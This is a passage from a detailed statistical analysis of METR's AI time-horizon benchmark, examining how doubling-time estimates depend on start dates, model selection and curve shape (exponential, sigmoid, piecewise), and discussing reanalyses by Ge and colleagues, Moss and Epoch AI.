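TH1.1 avoids these problems by starting with GPT-4. METR re-estimated 14 of its 33 models on the new suite, but not GPT-2 or GPT-3, which would have needed significant changes to the scaffold. A trend fitted only to models since GPT-4 needs no substitutes or filled-in scores, but it leaves out the first four of the seven years between GPT-2 and Claude Opus 4.6.

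Leaving out the early models makes the slope less certain because the data then cover a shorter period. A METR researcher pointed out that a forum reanalysis that did this covered only a third of the original range of dates, which makes the error bars on the slope three times larger. Together with the reanalysis's smaller set of tasks, this made them 6.9 times larger than in the original paper. The effect is smaller in METR's January 2026 figures. On TH1.0, the 95% interval for the doubling time is 162 to 223 days with the early models and 129 to 211 days without them.

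Starting the trend at GPT-4 also leaves the first point uncertain. Nguyen and Fithian put GPT-4's horizon at about four minutes (TH1.1), inside the flat region between 2 and 30 minutes.

Kwa and colleagues also compared the early models with the later trend by fitting a line to the 2023–2025 models without SWAA and extending it back to 2019. If the short questions gave badly wrong horizons, the early models should be far from that line. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the first version of their paper, put the growth rate of this line within 11% of the rate for the whole period. In the current version, which adds o3, the doubling time is 172 days for the later line and 207 days for the whole period, so growth on the later line is about 20% faster. Kwa and colleagues consider the difference within the margin of error.

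A hand calculation that extrapolates back from GPT-4's 5.4-minute horizon in March 2023 (TH1.0) at 172 days per doubling gives GPT-2 a horizon of 0.8 seconds in February 2019. METR measured two seconds, which is close for an extrapolation over four years and a 400-fold range. This agreement is the best evidence that the two groups of tasks belong on one chart, but it is not strong evidence, because the 172-day figure still depends on only two models from 2023.

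The agreement disappears with the newer suite. In TH1.1 (before the correction of 3 March 2026), the first GPT-4 has a horizon of 3.5 minutes, and horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023. Extending that trend back gives GPT-2 a horizon of 0.08 seconds, 1/25 of what METR measured. Either the SWAA horizons are much too long, or growth was slower before 2023 than it has been since.

Errors in SWAA are unlikely to explain the whole gap. The METR researcher acknowledged problems with the tasks, including that Claude wrote many of them, but doubted that another benchmark would change the horizons of GPT-2 and GPT-3 by a factor of ten. The corrections for guessing and tool use are also much smaller than 25-fold, and the tool-use correction would widen the gap. Slower growth before 2023 is therefore the more likely explanation for most of the gap, unless TH1.1 overstates the growth since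 then.

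## Does the growth rate depend on which models are counted and from what date?

The starting date changes METR's doubling time by more than a factor of two, while the choice of models seems to change it by only a few per cent. In METR's January 2026 estimates, the doubling time is 196 days for models since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes in November 2025. If the trends continued from there, a model would reach a one-month horizon in July 2028 at the 196-day doubling time, in September 2027 at 131 days and in February 2027 at 89 days. These are all TH1.1 figures from before the correction of 3 March 2026.

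### Keeping only the record-setters

METR fits its trend line only to frontier models, so the line follows a running maximum of the measured horizons. By January 2026, the fit included 17 of the 33 models with TH1.0 horizons and 11 of the 14 with TH1.1 horizons.

A measured horizon is the true horizon plus an error, and a model whose error is positive is more likely to set a record, so record-setters' horizons are overestimated on average. The size of the overestimate depends on how closely releases follow one another. The 95% interval for Opus 4.5, 170 to 729 minutes (TH1.1, before the correction), spans about two doublings, which corresponds to a standard error of about half a doubling. Models share part of this error. Kwa and colleagues found a correlation of 0.38 between models in how far they exceed the success rate that a task's length predicts. If the errors in the horizons are correlated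 as strongly, about 0.4 doublings of error would be specific to each model.

If the true horizon doubles every 131 days, a model released 100 days after the last record is 0.76 doublings better and has about a 91% chance of setting a new record. Nearly every model is then included in the trend fit, whether or not measurement error favored it, so the bias from counting only record-setting models is small. If the gap is only 30 days, the chance is about two in three, and measurement error matters more. When three equally good models come out together, the longest measured horizon is on average 0.34 doublings, or about 26%, above the true value.

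If every estimate were 26% too high, the whole trend line would be higher but the doubling time would be the same. The doubling time changes only if the bias grows over time. It may have grown, because METR measured only two models from 2023 and at least ten from 2025. If the bias rose steadily from zero in March 2023 to 0.34 doublings (about 26%) in November 2025, the true doubling time would be 137 days instead of 131.

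The rule also could not produce the trend by itself. If all 33 TH1.0 models had the same true horizon and their measurements differed only by random error with a standard deviation of 0.4 doublings, the highest measured horizon would typically be less than one doubling above the average. The measured horizon grew by 13 doublings from GPT-2 to Opus 4.5 (TH1.0).

METR's change of testing software gives a crude check on whether record horizons were partly luck. When METR retested five models on the TH1.0 tasks, the horizons of the four that had set records fell by 15% on average. The horizon of the fifth, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had not beaten GPT-5's record, rose by 34%. Lucky records would produce this pattern. But METR suspects that its old scaffold worked better with GPT-4o and o3, which would lower their horizons in the retest even if their records weren't lucky. The retest also used the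 same tasks, so it checks for luck in the runs but not in the choice of tasks.

A least-squares line through all ten 2025 models in METR's January table (TH1.0) gives a doubling time of about 150 days. A line through only the seven record-setters gives about 147 days and is about 6% higher. Counting only record-setters therefore made almost no difference in 2025, at least among models near the frontier, though the table omits the weaker models that METR also measured that year.

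Which models set records also depends on the success rate used. When GPT-5 came out, forum user tdko noted that Grok 4 had held the 50% record, at 1 hour 50 minutes, while o3 and Claude Opus 4 had shared the 80% record, at 20 minutes (TH1.0). A trend in 80% horizons that strictly included only record-setting models would leave out Grok 4.

### Models that METR leaves out

Goel wrote in *How to game the METR plot* that METR adds models only when it thinks they are likely to push the frontier. This is partly true. When METR moved to TH1.1, it skipped models that had been far from the frontier at release, because they were unlikely to change the trend. But the update log on METR's results page lists DeepSeek and Qwen models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2 Thinking, none of which set a record.

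METR warns readers not to treat its results page as a complete record of the most capable models. It prioritizes evaluations that help assess the risks of autonomous AI, and sometimes tests a model to answer a research question or out of curiosity. It publishes a model's horizon once the model is public and METR has an estimate it can stand behind. The page lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent models without a published horizon.

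METR's requirement of a reliable estimate is more likely to exclude the strongest models, because they are the hardest to measure on a nearly saturated task suite. Omitting models at random would only make the trend line less precise, but omitting a model that was ahead of the trend makes the line too flat, and omitting one that was behind makes it too steep.

The frontier rule can also hide a stall. If half a year passes without a new record, METR adds no point and the trend line keeps its slope, so the only sign of the stall on the chart would be the empty space at the right. At 131 days per doubling, the best model would by then be 1.4 doublings behind the trend.

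A line fitted through every model would show the stall, but it would have a different bias. Kwa and colleagues plotted their 12 frontier models and four others close to the frontier in an appendix, but their text gives no doubling time for all 16. That figure would depend on which weaker models METR had time to test. For example, adding the open-weight models of 2025 without comparable ones from 2023 would flatten the line even if the best models had improved at a steady pace. Moss's reanalysis of the TH1.1 data uses all the models, with an extra term that lets models from the same date differ in ability. Since 11 of the 14 models in METR's January version had set records, using all of them there is nearly the same as using only the record-setters.

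METR, like most benchmark developers, mostly makes tasks that models can't do yet but may manage in one or two years, according to Kwa's January note for METR. He accepts that this could introduce selection bias, even though METR tries to make the tasks equally fair to people and models. Choosing tasks because current models fail them would make those models look too weak compared with later ones, and growth look too fast, though nobody has measured the size of this effect.

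### Release dates

METR plots each model at the date its developer first announced it publicly. The delay between the end of training and the announcement varies. If it were constant, every point would shift later by the same amount, and the doubling time would not change.

If developers took six months to release a finished model in 2023 but only two months in 2025, then GPT-4 and Opus 4.5, released 986 days apart, were finished about 1,106 days apart, and the doubling time would be 12% longer. Kwa and colleagues also tried using estimated training dates. They describe their results as largely robust to all the alternatives they tried, but give no figure for this one.

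The date of METR's own test matters less. METR tests some models before their public release, and an evaluation takes at least one or two weeks, but neither affects the date at which a model appears on the chart. Testing before release can affect the measured horizon if the developer keeps improving the model after the test. METR labels its entry for Claude Mythos Preview "early" for this reason or a similar one.

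Model launches also cluster. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and Claude Opus 4.5 came out five days apart in November 2025, with horizons of 173 and 289 minutes (TH1.0). Joining those two points gives a doubling time of one week, which doesn't measure the pace of progress because the models came from different companies and had probably been in development for months.

When several models are released close together, a few days can decide whether one sets a record and is included in the trend fit. Claude Opus 4.1 came out two days before GPT-5 in August 2025, and its horizon of 114 minutes (TH1.0) set a record by beating Grok 4's 109. If Anthropic had released it three days later, GPT-5's 138 minutes would have excluded it. Including it hardly changes the slope, because the two models have almost the same release date, but the least-squares fit then has two points for that week instead of one.

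### Joining two points at a time

The effect of the starting date is easiest to see by comparing two models at a time. The doubling time between them is the number of days between their releases divided by the number of doublings, which is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of their horizons. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to Opus 4.5, for example, the horizon rose from 3.5 to 320 minutes, which is 6.5 doublings in 986 days, or one every 151 days. The table gives the doubling time from other starting models to Opus 4.5. The horizons come from METR's January 2026 post, so the TH1.1 values do not include the correction of 3 March 2026.

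| Starting model | Days to Opus 4.5 | Doublings (TH1.1) | Doubling time, TH1.1 | Doubling time, TH1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 986 | 6.5 | 151 days | 172 days |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 749 | 6.5 | 116 days | 147 days |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 560 | 6.0 | 93 days | 113 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 273 | 2.4 | 113 days | 115 days |
| o3 (April 2025) | 222 | 1.4 | 158 days | 137 days |
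| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 109 | 0.6 | 188 days | 102 days |

The two versions of GPT-4 came out eight months apart but have almost the same TH1.1 horizon, 3.5 and 3.6 minutes. Starting from the later version excludes those eight months and shortens the doubling time from 151 days to 116. GPT-4o had a horizon of only about five minutes, so starting there excludes another six months of slow growth. This slow period accounts for most of the difference between METR's doubling times of 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024, whether growth really changed pace around 2024 or the suite measures the GPT-4 generation badly.

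METR's fitted line for models since 2023 is steeper than a straight line from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5. At the fitted rate of 131 days per doubling, the horizon would have doubled 7.5 times between those two models, one more doubling than METR measured. The fit also uses the models in between, and those from 2024 pull the line down in the middle while those from 2025 pull it up.

The bottom rows are much less reliable than the top ones. With a standard error of half a doubling in each horizon, the number of doublings between two models has a 95% interval of about ±1.4 if the errors are independent. The resulting interval for the doubling time up to Opus 4.5 is 125 to 192 days starting from the first GPT-4, 72 to 265 days starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 55 days to no growth starting from GPT-5. Shared errors would narrow these ranges somewhat. The GPT-5 row also changes most between the suites,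 from 102 days to 188, because GPT-5's horizon rose far more than Opus 4.5's when METR changed the tasks.

Fits that start late have the same weakness. The forum post *METR Time Horizons*, written after TH1.1 came out, gives a doubling time of about four months for models from 2024 and 2025, and about three months for models from 2025 alone. The post combines the two into 3.5 months, or roughly tenfold growth per year. METR's doubling time of 89 days since 2024 would mean 17-fold growth per year. A least-squares line through the four record-setting models from 2025 in METR's January table (TH1.1, before the correction) gives a doubling time of about 120 days, so even the 2025 figure depends on which few models are included.

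Kwa and colleagues encountered this problem earlier. Their exploratory fit to models from 2024 alone, without the very short SWAA tasks, gave a doubling time of about three months. With all the TH1.0 tasks, it was 143 days. They said they had little confidence in the trend for 2024 and 2025 because only seven frontier models came out in that period.

The end date also matters, but less. Kwa and colleagues' trend from 2019 to April 2025 has a doubling time of 207 days (TH1.0). METR's January figure, which includes the rest of 2025, is 196 days. A chart on the website *Old/New* by Poleg, with data up to April 2026, shows METR's fit with a doubling time of about 188 days.

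### How uncertain is the doubling time?

METR's bootstrap resamples the tasks and fits a new trend line each time, so the interval for the trend reflects uncertainty in the horizons. For models since 2023, the estimated doubling time is 131 days, with a 95% interval of 107 to 161 days (TH1.1, before the correction). METR published no interval for the 89-day doubling time estimated for models since 2024.

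The standard formula for the error of a fitted slope gives a doubling-time interval of about 117 to 150 days for 11 models spread evenly over the 986 days from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5, if each has an independent error of half a doubling. METR's interval is more than 50% wider. One likely reason is that models of similar ability share errors. If the suite's long tasks happen to be easy for AI, the horizons of all the latest models will be too long, which makes the fitted line too steep. Kwa and colleagues' argument that shared errors cancel holds only for errors that affect early and late models equally.

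For nine models spread over the 560 days since GPT-4o, the same formula gives an interval of about 77 to 106 days around METR's estimate of 89 days. The real interval is probably wider, for the same reason, so it overlaps or nearly overlaps the lower part of the interval for the trend since 2023, even though the central estimates differ by nearly a third.

METR warns that the drop in doubling time from 165 days on TH1.0 to 131 days on TH1.1 is more surprising than the TH1.0 interval of 129 to 211 days suggests. The new estimate falls within that interval, but the interval describes how far the estimate might move with an entirely new set of tasks, and the two suites share most of their tasks.

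The intervals also take the list of models as given. Kwa and colleagues tested the effect of that list separately, in a sensitivity analysis of when the horizon will reach one month. They made 10,000 random changes of each kind, resampling the tasks, the runs or the models, or adding noise to the human times. The 80% interval for the date was about two years wide, with a central estimate of mid-2029. They found a low probability that the doubling time was much longer than eight months. If the faster trend of 2024 and 2025 continued instead, the horizon would have about a 50% chance of reaching one month in 2027 or even late 2026. Most of their uncertainty about the forecast came from two things outside the analysis, which were possible changes in the trend and whether the tasks represent real work.

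Moss objects that METR first estimates each model's horizon and then fits the trend as if those estimates were exact, relying on the bootstrap to make up for this. He instead estimates task difficulty, model ability and the trend together. In a joint fit, a model with little informative data has less influence on the trend, whereas METR's least-squares line gives every model the same weight.

The objection is correct, and Kwa and colleagues concede that estimating in several stages loses information and that an end-to-end method could use the data better. In 2025 this made little difference, since a weighted fit gave nearly the same result. Equal weights are harder to defend for the newest models. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6, 5.3 to 66 hours (TH1.1, after the correction), implies a standard error of about 0.9 doublings, twice that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If measurement error were the only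 reason models missed the trend line, Opus 4.6 should get less than a quarter of Sonnet's weight. Models' true horizons also vary around the line, so the right weight is higher than that, but still well below equal.

The commenter who refitted the horizons without a logistic curve replied to such worries that changing a horizon by 75% to 150% does not affect the overall trend, because the chart is logarithmic. A 150% increase is 1.3 doublings. An increase of that size in the newest of 11 evenly spaced models since 2023 would shorten the fitted doubling time from 131 days to about 121, and it would change the line from GPT-2 to o3 even less. But if Opus 4.5's horizon increased by the same percentage, the doubling time calculated from only GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 would drop from 188 days to 57.

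The reply is right about how a single model's error affects the long trend. It doesn't cover errors that affect most of the recent models in the same direction, such as the penalty that steepened the line until METR removed it in March.

Even so, the trend since 2023 hardly changed. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that METR's fit gave a doubling time of 131 days (interval 107 to 161) before the correction and 129 days (104 to 158) after it. The newer fit also includes models from early 2026, such as Opus 4.6, whose long horizons presumably offset the slowdown from the correction.

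## Is the growth exponential, and can the data tell?

An exponential curve fits the horizons measured so far, but curves that speed up or level off fit about as well and predict very different future horizons. In February 2026, three researchers argued that growth had already passed its turning point, but models released since have contradicted their forecast. It is harder to tell whether growth is speeding up, because a gradual bend in the trend can be smaller than the error in a single horizon estimate.

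### The curves in METR's paper

Kwa and colleagues fitted three curves to the horizons of their frontier models (TH1.0). A straight line adds the same number of minutes to the horizon every year, an exponential multiplies it by the same factor every year, and a hyperbola grows ever faster until it becomes infinite on a particular date. The exponential explained at least 96% of the variation, and the other two fit poorly.

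Kwa and colleagues decided against more flexible curves because, with only 12 models and a good two-parameter fit, extra parameters would probably fit noise. One option was the double exponential, whose growth rate itself grows. It can always fit at least as well as the ordinary exponential, which is a special case of it. Another was the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that starts like an exponential and flattens towards a ceiling. It uses the same function σ as METR's success curve, with release date in place of human time. Kwa and colleagues wrote that without any sign of levelling off, it is "essentially impossible to predict when or if it will plateau".

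If growth in time horizons is sigmoid, a slowdown would be hard to see in any one model until the horizon had reached nearly a third of its ceiling. A sigmoid at 10% of its ceiling is 10% below the exponential it initially followed, and at 25% of its ceiling it is 25% below. The error in a typical horizon estimate is about half a doubling, which can make the estimate 29% too short. Several models in a row would reveal the slowdown somewhat earlier.

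### A turning point in June 2025?

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, found that the slowdown had already begun. The three researchers, from the University of Pennsylvania and its Wharton School, took 15 frontier models from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (TH1.0) and fitted the curve

h = γ σ(δ₁d + δ₂)

Here h is the 50% horizon, d is the release date and γ is the ceiling. The parameters δ₁ and δ₂ set how steep the curve is and when it reaches its inflection, the date after which the horizon's daily gains shrink. The fitted values minimise the average squared difference between the curve and the measured horizons.

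The fitted sigmoid's inflection point was 6 June 2025, eight months before the preprint. Its average squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. If the horizons are in minutes, the typical miss is about five minutes for the sigmoid and 18 for the exponential. Ge and colleagues concluded that a plateau in the near future is at least plausible. They contrast this with an estimate they attribute to METR, which puts the inflection far in the future. In the current version of its paper, METR gives no such estimate when discussing alternative curves and argues only that nobody can predict a plateau yet.

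The way they measured error favours the sigmoid. METR's line minimises errors in the logarithm of the horizon, so a miss by a factor of two counts the same for every model. In raw minutes the longest horizons dominate:

| Model (horizon in TH1.0) | Size of the miss | Added to the average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (173 minutes) | 20% | 80 |
| GPT-4, March 2023 (5.4 minutes) | Twice too long | 2 |
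| GPT-2 (2 seconds) | 100 times too long | 0.7 |

The comparison is therefore almost entirely about the models of 2025. It also favours the sigmoid, because Ge and colleagues fitted that curve to minimise squared error in raw minutes and METR did not fit its exponential that way. By a rough calculation, an exponential fitted to the same models in raw minutes has an average squared error of about 90, so most of the gap between 340 and 27 comes from the choice of error to minimise. The remaining gap is less impressive because the sigmoid has three parameters and the exponential has two. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not fair and that they tested every curve on the same data they had fitted it to.

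The sigmoid also implies a ceiling that later models have passed. A sigmoid reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, which in this fit is in early June 2025. METR measured o3, released that April, at 94 minutes and Grok 4, released in July, at 109 minutes (TH1.0), so the fitted curve must be near 100 minutes at the inflection. That puts the ceiling at about 200 minutes.

| Model | Suite | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Horizon divided by the 200-minute ceiling |
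|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | TH1.0 | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 50 min to 21 h | 1.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | TH1.1, after the correction of 3 March 2026 | 11 h 59 min | 5.3 to 66 h | 3.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | TH1.1, after the correction | At least 16 h | 8.5 to 55 h | At least 4.8 |

Opus 4.5 came out five days after the last model in the fit, and METR published its horizon two months before the date on the preprint. Its interval includes 200 minutes, so Opus 4.5 alone does not refute the sigmoid. Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview are stronger evidence, but METR measured them on a different suite. Among the models for which METR published horizons on both suites in January, GPT-5 had the largest increase, at 55%. Raising the ceiling by the same proportion gives about five hours and ten minutes, which is still just below the lower limit for Opus 4.6 and far below the one for Mythos Preview.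 METR's Alexander Barry estimated a horizon of 7 hours 11 minutes for Opus 4.6 from private tasks alone, which is still above the raised ceiling. A plateau at three to five hours is therefore very unlikely, although a sigmoid with a later inflection and a much higher ceiling remains possible.

Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* ranks the Wharton forecast first among cases in which people expected a trend to flatten and it did not. Second are the forecasts, repeated year after year, that growth in solar power deployment would level off. According to the post, every exponential must end, but there is no reason why it should end when someone analyses it.

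The sigmoid also fits the earlier data poorly. With a ceiling of 200 minutes and a horizon of 39 minutes (TH1.0) in December 2024, when o1 came out, it doubles about every 89 days before the inflection. That implies a horizon of 22 seconds for GPT-4 in March 2023, whereas METR measured 5.4 minutes, and makes GPT-2's horizon about 10,000 times too short. These errors are small in raw minutes but large on a logarithmic scale. On that scale a sigmoid can only get flatter with time, so it cannot follow a trend that was slow before 2024 and faster afterwards.

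### Base capability times reasoning

Ge and colleagues have a second proposal, which can produce a period of faster growth. They suggest that ordinary language models were approaching a plateau when developers began to train them to reason at length before answering, starting with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024. The horizon is then a product:

h = γ₁ b (1 + γ₂ r)

The base capability b and the reasoning capability r are each a sigmoid in the release date, and r is zero for models without reasoning training. The parameters γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each contributes. Reasoning multiplies base capability, so a new technology can keep total capability growing while an older one levels off.

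This curve was fitted to the individual passes and failures in METR's data rather than to the time horizons. In this fit, the base capability reached its inflection point on 21 November 2024, and the reasoning capability would reach its own on 6 June 2026, four months after the preprint. The resulting forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens.

The forecast was already too low by then. Starting from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes (TH1.0), a doubling time of 196 days gives only about six and a half hours by July 2026, but METR's estimate for Opus 4.6, released in February, is 12 hours (TH1.1, after the correction of 3 March 2026). This test is weaker than the one for the single sigmoid because the interval for Opus 4.6 is wide and the suite changed between the two estimates.

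Ge and colleagues also replaced the two sigmoids in their product with exponentials. The average squared error was 2,875, against 204 for the sigmoid version, and they took this as a sign that sigmoid growth is more plausible. But the exponential version reduces to METR's single exponential when the reasoning term is zero, so its error could not have exceeded METR's 340 if both had been fitted to the same target. The error is so large because they fitted the curve to one target and measured its error against another. An error of about 208 minutes on the newest AI model alone would account for the entire 2,875.

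The preprint also contains a theorem about a product of several sigmoids with evenly spaced inflections. Such a product grows exponentially before the first inflection, grows more and more slowly between the first and the last, and then levels off. In the theorem, every component contributes exponential growth from the start, so the growth rate can only fall. In the horizon formula, the 1 in the brackets means that reasoning adds nothing until it is introduced, so the theorem doesn't describe the speed-up that the formula was meant to explain.

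Both versions level off because Ge and colleagues assume that each technology levels off and that no new one follows. They acknowledge this and leave it to others to judge whether another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning will come. They also call continued exponential growth plausible and say their aim is to show how fragile the forecasts are. *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICML, has almost the same abstract as their paper, but its title makes a much firmer claim.

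### Four trends that fit equally well

Jonas Moss's February 2026 reanalysis is better evidence that forecasts are fragile. In his joint fit to the TH1.1 data, whose newest model is GPT-5.2, he tried four curves for the growth of ability over time. Linear growth in ability corresponds to exponential growth in the time horizon. The fitted quadratic and power-law curves both accelerate, and the fourth curve saturates.

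All four fitted the data almost equally well. Their Brier scores, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the actual outcome, were all about 0.067. On a second measure, which estimates how well a fit predicts results left out of it, they differed by at most about six points.

Thomas Kwa of METR replied that the data go back to 2019, and that he expected only the linear shape and a slightly accelerating power law to fit the whole period well. When Moss then added the TH1.0 models, the largest difference shrank to about three points, so the older data did not separate the shapes either. He did notice a kink before Claude 3.5 Sonnet that no single smooth curve fit well.

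The four trend shapes nearly tied partly because of how he tested them. His fit lets each model's ability depart from the trend, so a model's results on other tasks determine its ability quite precisely, and the shape of the trend hardly affects the prediction for one more task. The shapes would score almost the same on this test even if one of them forecast new models much better. To tell them apart, an analyst has to fit each shape to only the earlier models and predict the later ones.

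The curves give very different forecasts. The saturating curve almost never reaches a one-month horizon. In one of Moss's scenarios, which weights the two accelerating curves equally, the 80% horizon reaches 125 years in about April 2031. AI Futures, a forecasting group, links that length to an AI that could fully automate coding. The exponential reaches it about 1.7 years later.

The AI Futures forecast depends even more on the shape of the trend. According to *AGI both does and doesn't have an infinite time horizon*, its most important parameter is d, which sets how much easier or harder each doubling is than the last. Growth is exponential if d is 1 and faster than exponential if d is below 1. With the default settings, changing d from 0.92 to 1 moves the forecast arrival of superintelligence from July 2034 to after 2045. With another set of parameters, changing d from 0.85 to 1 moves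 it from December 2027 to November 2034.

Exponential growth is hard to distinguish in horizon data from growth in which each doubling takes 92% as long as the one before. Under this simplified model of acceleration, starting from METR's doubling time of 131 days (TH1.1, before the correction), the horizon would double 6.1 times in 655 days, compared with five times under exponential growth. But the best straight line through the measurements on a logarithmic chart would stay within about a quarter of a doubling of the accelerating curve, which is half the typical error in one horizon. After about four and a half years, the accelerating horizon would be infinite, while the exponential one would have doubled about 12 times.

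### Did the growth rate change in 2024?

The growth rate can also change abruptly. METR's estimated doubling times are shorter for later starting dates, which suggests a change around 2024 but isn't a test for one. Kwa and colleagues found that o3 was significantly above the long-run trend (p = 0.006) and said this might mean that growth was faster in 2024 and early 2025. They left a formal test for a change in slope to later work.

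The data science undergraduate who added measurement error to Moss's analysis also fitted a trend made of two straight lines. The best-fitting break was in early 2024, when the slope rose almost eightfold, from 0.41 to 3.14. The student then used stacking, which looks for the mixture of models that best predicts held-out results, and the two-slope trend got 64% of the weight against a single straight line. The two fit almost equally well, so the student called the result "a lean, not a clear win".

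The slope before the break is especially doubtful because it depends heavily on the two versions of GPT-4. Their horizons are in the range where how long a task takes humans is a poor guide to how hard it is for AI, so the slow early growth could come partly from the task suite.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested how well curves predict later models, which Moss's comparison did not do. Epoch fitted eight curves to the data up to a cutoff date, predicted the results of models released afterwards, then moved the cutoff forward by one model and repeated the process. It judged the curves mainly by their error over the six months after each cutoff. It ran this test on four measures of AI capability from 2023 onwards, including the logarithm of the TH1.1 horizon.

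Epoch AI found that two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the others, predicted best overall on three of the measures, including METR's. The reasoning models had a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several smoothly accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate. To judge how close their predictive performance was, it removed data points one at a time and counted how often a different curve predicted best.

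The fourth measure, based on the machine learning benchmark WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML allows models only five attempts and no outside tools, unlike the work developers have recently trained models for. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it could easily miss a change. The other three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can use those checks for training. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on work without such checks.

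This is the best evidence so far of a real change in 2024, but it has two limits as a guide to the future. First, Epoch AI separated reasoning models from other models in hindsight, and nobody in 2023 could have predicted from the horizons that the split would be needed. Second, none of the eight curves was a sigmoid. One allowed a single break, which could have been a slowdown, but the exercise did not otherwise test for levelling off.

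Epoch AI and Ge and colleagues agree that reasoning training drove recent growth, but they differ on whether reasoning models will keep improving at their faster rate or soon use up the gains. Kwa and colleagues had described both possibilities in 2025, writing that training models to act over many steps might keep raising time horizons efficiently or might give a one-time boost from the easiest improvements. They thought faster growth more likely, but expected limits on computing power to slow it somewhat.

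The date of the last change also matters to anyone who treats the trend as a black box. Astral Codex Ten suggests Lindy's law as the default in that case. Under this law, a process will last about as long again as it already has. In a common version, a trend that is T years old has a chance of s/(T + s) of ending within the next s years. If the trend began in 2019, it was seven years old in 2026 and had a 22% chance of ending within two years, but if the present trend began with a break in early 2024, it was only about two years old and the chance was 50%.

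### Comparing models with people at each task length

The choice of measure can also change the apparent shape of the growth. The forum post *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes dropping METR's 50% threshold and instead measuring the task length at which a model stops being more reliable than people. It argues that a fixed 50% is an odd standard for human-level ability because people do not pass half of all long tasks either.

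METR's data allow this comparison because the people it timed also failed many tasks. Their own success curve has a 50% horizon of 98 minutes and a slope β of about 0.55 (TH1.0). The human-relative horizon t\* is the length at which the two curves cross:

log t\* = (β log h − β_H log h_H) / (β − β_H)

The subscript H marks the human values. GPT-5 has a horizon of 137 minutes and a slope of about 0.84, so it is more reliable than people on short tasks, but its success rate falls faster as tasks get longer. The curves cross at a task length of about four and a half hours.

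The human-relative horizon doubled every 1.9 months, while METR's 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period. Growth in the human-relative horizon also looked faster than exponential. The post compared an exponential with a hyperbola using Akaike weights, which add up to one and penalise extra parameters. The hyperbola's weight was 0.99 for the human-relative horizon and 0.45 for METR's 50% horizon. These weights leave out GPT-2 and GPT-3, and the post warns that they depend heavily on which AI models are included.

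The formula makes such growth likely. As a model's slope approaches the human slope, the denominator approaches zero and the human-relative horizon goes to infinity, even though the model's 50% horizon remains finite. Claude Opus 4.5, with a slope of about 0.58, nearly reached that point, so small changes in the human curve have very large effects, as seen in the post's figures (all TH1.0).

| Human success rate on 16-hour tasks | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Claude Opus 4.5 | Projected date when models match people at every length |
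|---|---|---|---|
| 22% (METR's human curve) | 440 minutes | 444 billion minutes | 2 September 2026 |
| 50% (hypothetical) | 39.4 minutes | 35.9 minutes | 28 December 2026 |
| 80% (hypothetical) | Not given | Not given | 16 April 2027 |

The 444 billion minutes are about 845,000 years. If people did a little over twice as well on the longest tasks, Opus 4.5's horizon would be 36 minutes, which would put the model behind GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The post says not to take the 444 billion figure literally and concludes that METR needs better human data. It presents the projected dates as some reassurance, since they move by only a few months. But those dates come from a hyperbola fitted to a small number of models before Opus 4.5, and the suite has no tasks over 30 hours, so it can't test a claim about every length.

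METR's human success rates are probably too low for this purpose. Its contractors could spend up to eight hours on a task, so Kwa and colleagues would have expected a human horizon of about eight hours, but they measured about an hour and a half. They attribute the gap to the pay scheme and to contractors lacking the right expertise for some tasks. A commenter under the post asked what it would mean for a hired person to have a 50% chance on a year-long task, since someone who fails in one year might succeed in two. According to the post, long tasks on METR's scale might be difficult as well as long, like proving a hard theorem, though nobody knows what such tasks would look like.

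The same commenter saw no steady trend in the slopes. The ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons, which depends only on the slope, was 5.5 for the first GPT-4, 4.4 for o3, 5.4 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and 10.6 for Opus 4.5 (TH1.0). The post's author replied that the slopes of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 did move towards the human value (p about 0.04). Across all companies, the trend was significant only with Opus 4.5 included.

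A more basic problem with using the slope in this way is that a model can match the human slope by failing more easy tasks. Opus 4.5 was in fact less reliable on short tasks than earlier models. In one test, METR's Barry gave Opus 4.6 a hypothetical perfect record on tasks under 15 minutes. This change raises the model's slope from about 0.6 to above 0.9 and cuts its human-relative horizon, the task length at which its curve crosses METR's human curve, from millions of years to roughly 100 hours (TH1.1 after the correction for the model, TH1.0 for the human curve).

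## Is horizon growth only benchmark accuracy in another unit?

On a fixed set of tasks, a model's 50% horizon is close to an exponential function of the share of tasks it passes, so steady gains in accuracy appear on METR's chart as regular doublings. But the human completion times also give the score a unit that stays roughly stable when the tasks change. It is less clear that a doubling always represents the same amount of progress.

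Goel raised the objection in *How to game the METR plot*, writing that the exponential trend follows "almost tautologically" from the logistic fit. A commenter under the post quantified the objection. In August 2026, Gregory Lewis included it in a longer argument that nobody has a good scale for AI capability. He compared METR's horizons with the models' raw scores and found that each doubling of the horizon corresponds to a gain of about six percentage points in raw score.

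### From a score to a horizon

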